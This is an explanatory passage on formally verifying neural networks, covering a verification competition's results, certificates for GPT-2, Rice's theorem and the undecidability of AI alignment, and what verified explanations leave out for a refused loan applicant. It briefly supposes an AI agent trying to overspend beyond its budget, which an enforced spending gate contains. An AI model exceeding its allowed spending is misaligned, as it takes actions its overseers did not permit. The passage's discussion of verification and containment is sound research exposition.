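| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Changing every pixel by up to 1/255 doesn't change the label | 123 proved, 77 unsettled |

Verifiers have improved a great deal. Some of the collision-avoidance problems originally took days or never finished, but α,β-CROWN solved each of them within two minutes. The results for the controllers are true invariants because they show that no safe state leads to an unsafe one.

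The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The transformers are tiny compared with VGG16, but they multiply varying quantities together, which makes their outputs hard to bound. The transformer test also excluded every case that a simple method could prove. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition. The transformer test is bad at exposing false proofs because its designers also removed the cases where they could find a counterexample.

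A verifier may itself have bugs. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems without a recorded error, although an AI coding tool wrote it in two months. The organisers want verifiers to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check, so that nobody has to trust the verifier's own code.

Training a network to be verifiable makes its behaviour easier to bound but lowers its accuracy. Six image classifiers in the competition were trained this way. The best of them at recognising ten kinds of object classified 85% of test images correctly, while ordinary networks exceed 95%. For 60% of the images, a verifier could prove that the network's answer was right and would stay right if every pixel changed by up to 2/255.

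For language models, the results are much weaker. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested whether GPT-2's next token stays the same when the numbers representing a short prompt change slightly. At one size of change, the method certified that the token would stay the same for 40% of the prompts. These certificates are not strict proofs, because they rely on a safety factor that the researchers raised from 1.5 to 2 to eliminate false certificates. GPT-2 is also small by today's standards, and a guarantee that one token stays the same is much weaker than a guarantee that a model never gives dangerous advice.

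Verifiers can work without an explanation that people can read. Such an explanation can greatly reduce the computation a proof takes, as it did for the networks that find the largest of four numbers, but it doesn't automatically make the guarantee strong.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Rice published a theorem that people often cite as proof that nobody can verify AI systems. It concerns properties that depend only on the outputs a program gives for its inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no method can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has it.

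*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the proof, which relies on the halting problem. Take the property "never reveals the password, and answers every question". Suppose we want to know whether a program M stops. We write a new program that first runs M and then, if M stops, answers questions as a program with the property would. The new program has the property if M stops, but lacks it if M runs forever, because it then never answers anything. A method that could always tell whether a program has the property would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

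*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) correctly concludes that no method can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned with a given standard, but the theorem has limits that matter in practice.

- It rules out one method that works for all programs, not a proof about a particular program.
- It rules out a method that always answers yes or no. A verifier that sometimes gives up is allowed.
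- It doesn't cover properties of the program's text or running time, such as whether it stops within a million steps on a given input.
- It doesn't apply to one pass through a network of fixed size, which always finishes and has finitely many possible inputs. Checking all of them is possible in principle, though 64 tokens of text for Llama 3 70B can take about 10³²⁷ forms.

Engineers can also avoid the problem by designing systems that guarantee the property they need. No method can tell, for every possible agent, whether it will ever try to overspend, but a gate that enforces a spending limit keeps any agent behind it within budget. Melo and colleagues similarly recommend building AI systems from operations already proved to be aligned, and requiring the systems to stop after a finite number of steps. This approach works only if the combined system keeps the property that its parts have.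 For example, two gates that each enforce a £1,000 limit allow £2,000 of spending in total.

### What a certificate leaves out

Many properties that people care about, such as "doesn't manipulate customers", have no formal statement, so a verifier has nothing to prove. Researchers can replace such a property with one they can state, but the replacement may not match the original. One set of problems in the competition concerned a classifier that recognises when people ask a chatbot whether it is human, or ask for medical advice. To represent every way of phrasing a question, the designers turned several versions of it into lists of 30 numbers and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The verifier then had to prove that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box.

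Of the 1,080 boxes, α,β-CROWN proved 418 safe and found counterexamples in the other 662. These results are exact for the boxes but only suggestive for questions, because a counterexample may be a point that doesn't correspond to any sentence, and a new phrasing of the question may fall outside the box.

A bound also doesn't help much with repairs. If an agent keeps ordering the wrong parts, the gate limits the loss to £1,000 but doesn't reveal the cause. A counterexample from a verifier is more useful, because engineers can retrain the network on it. The tools behind the controller problems include such training. Retraining can make the network satisfy the tested property without anyone finding out what was wrong, but then nobody knows whether the same fault affects untested properties.

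A succinct proof would assure the applicant whom the bank refused that the approved network made the decision, and a verifier might prove that the network obeys the bank's rules, but neither would tell her what counted against her. American law requires lenders to give the main reasons when they refuse credit, and many people would think she deserved them even without such a law. Knowing the reasons would let her correct a mistake in her records, change her circumstances or argue that the decision was unfair.

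Bassan and colleagues use a verifier to find sufficient reasons for a neural network's decisions. A sufficient reason is a set of inputs that, when held fixed, guarantees the decision even if the other inputs vary within a given range. To save time, the researchers first merge similar neurons to make a smaller network, built so that any sufficient reason for its decision is also one for the original network's.

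The applicant could then see a proof that her debts alone guaranteed the network's refusal. She could still ask why debts of that size should rule out a loan. To answer, the bank would need evidence about borrowers and a defence of its policy, and analysing the network alone can provide neither.
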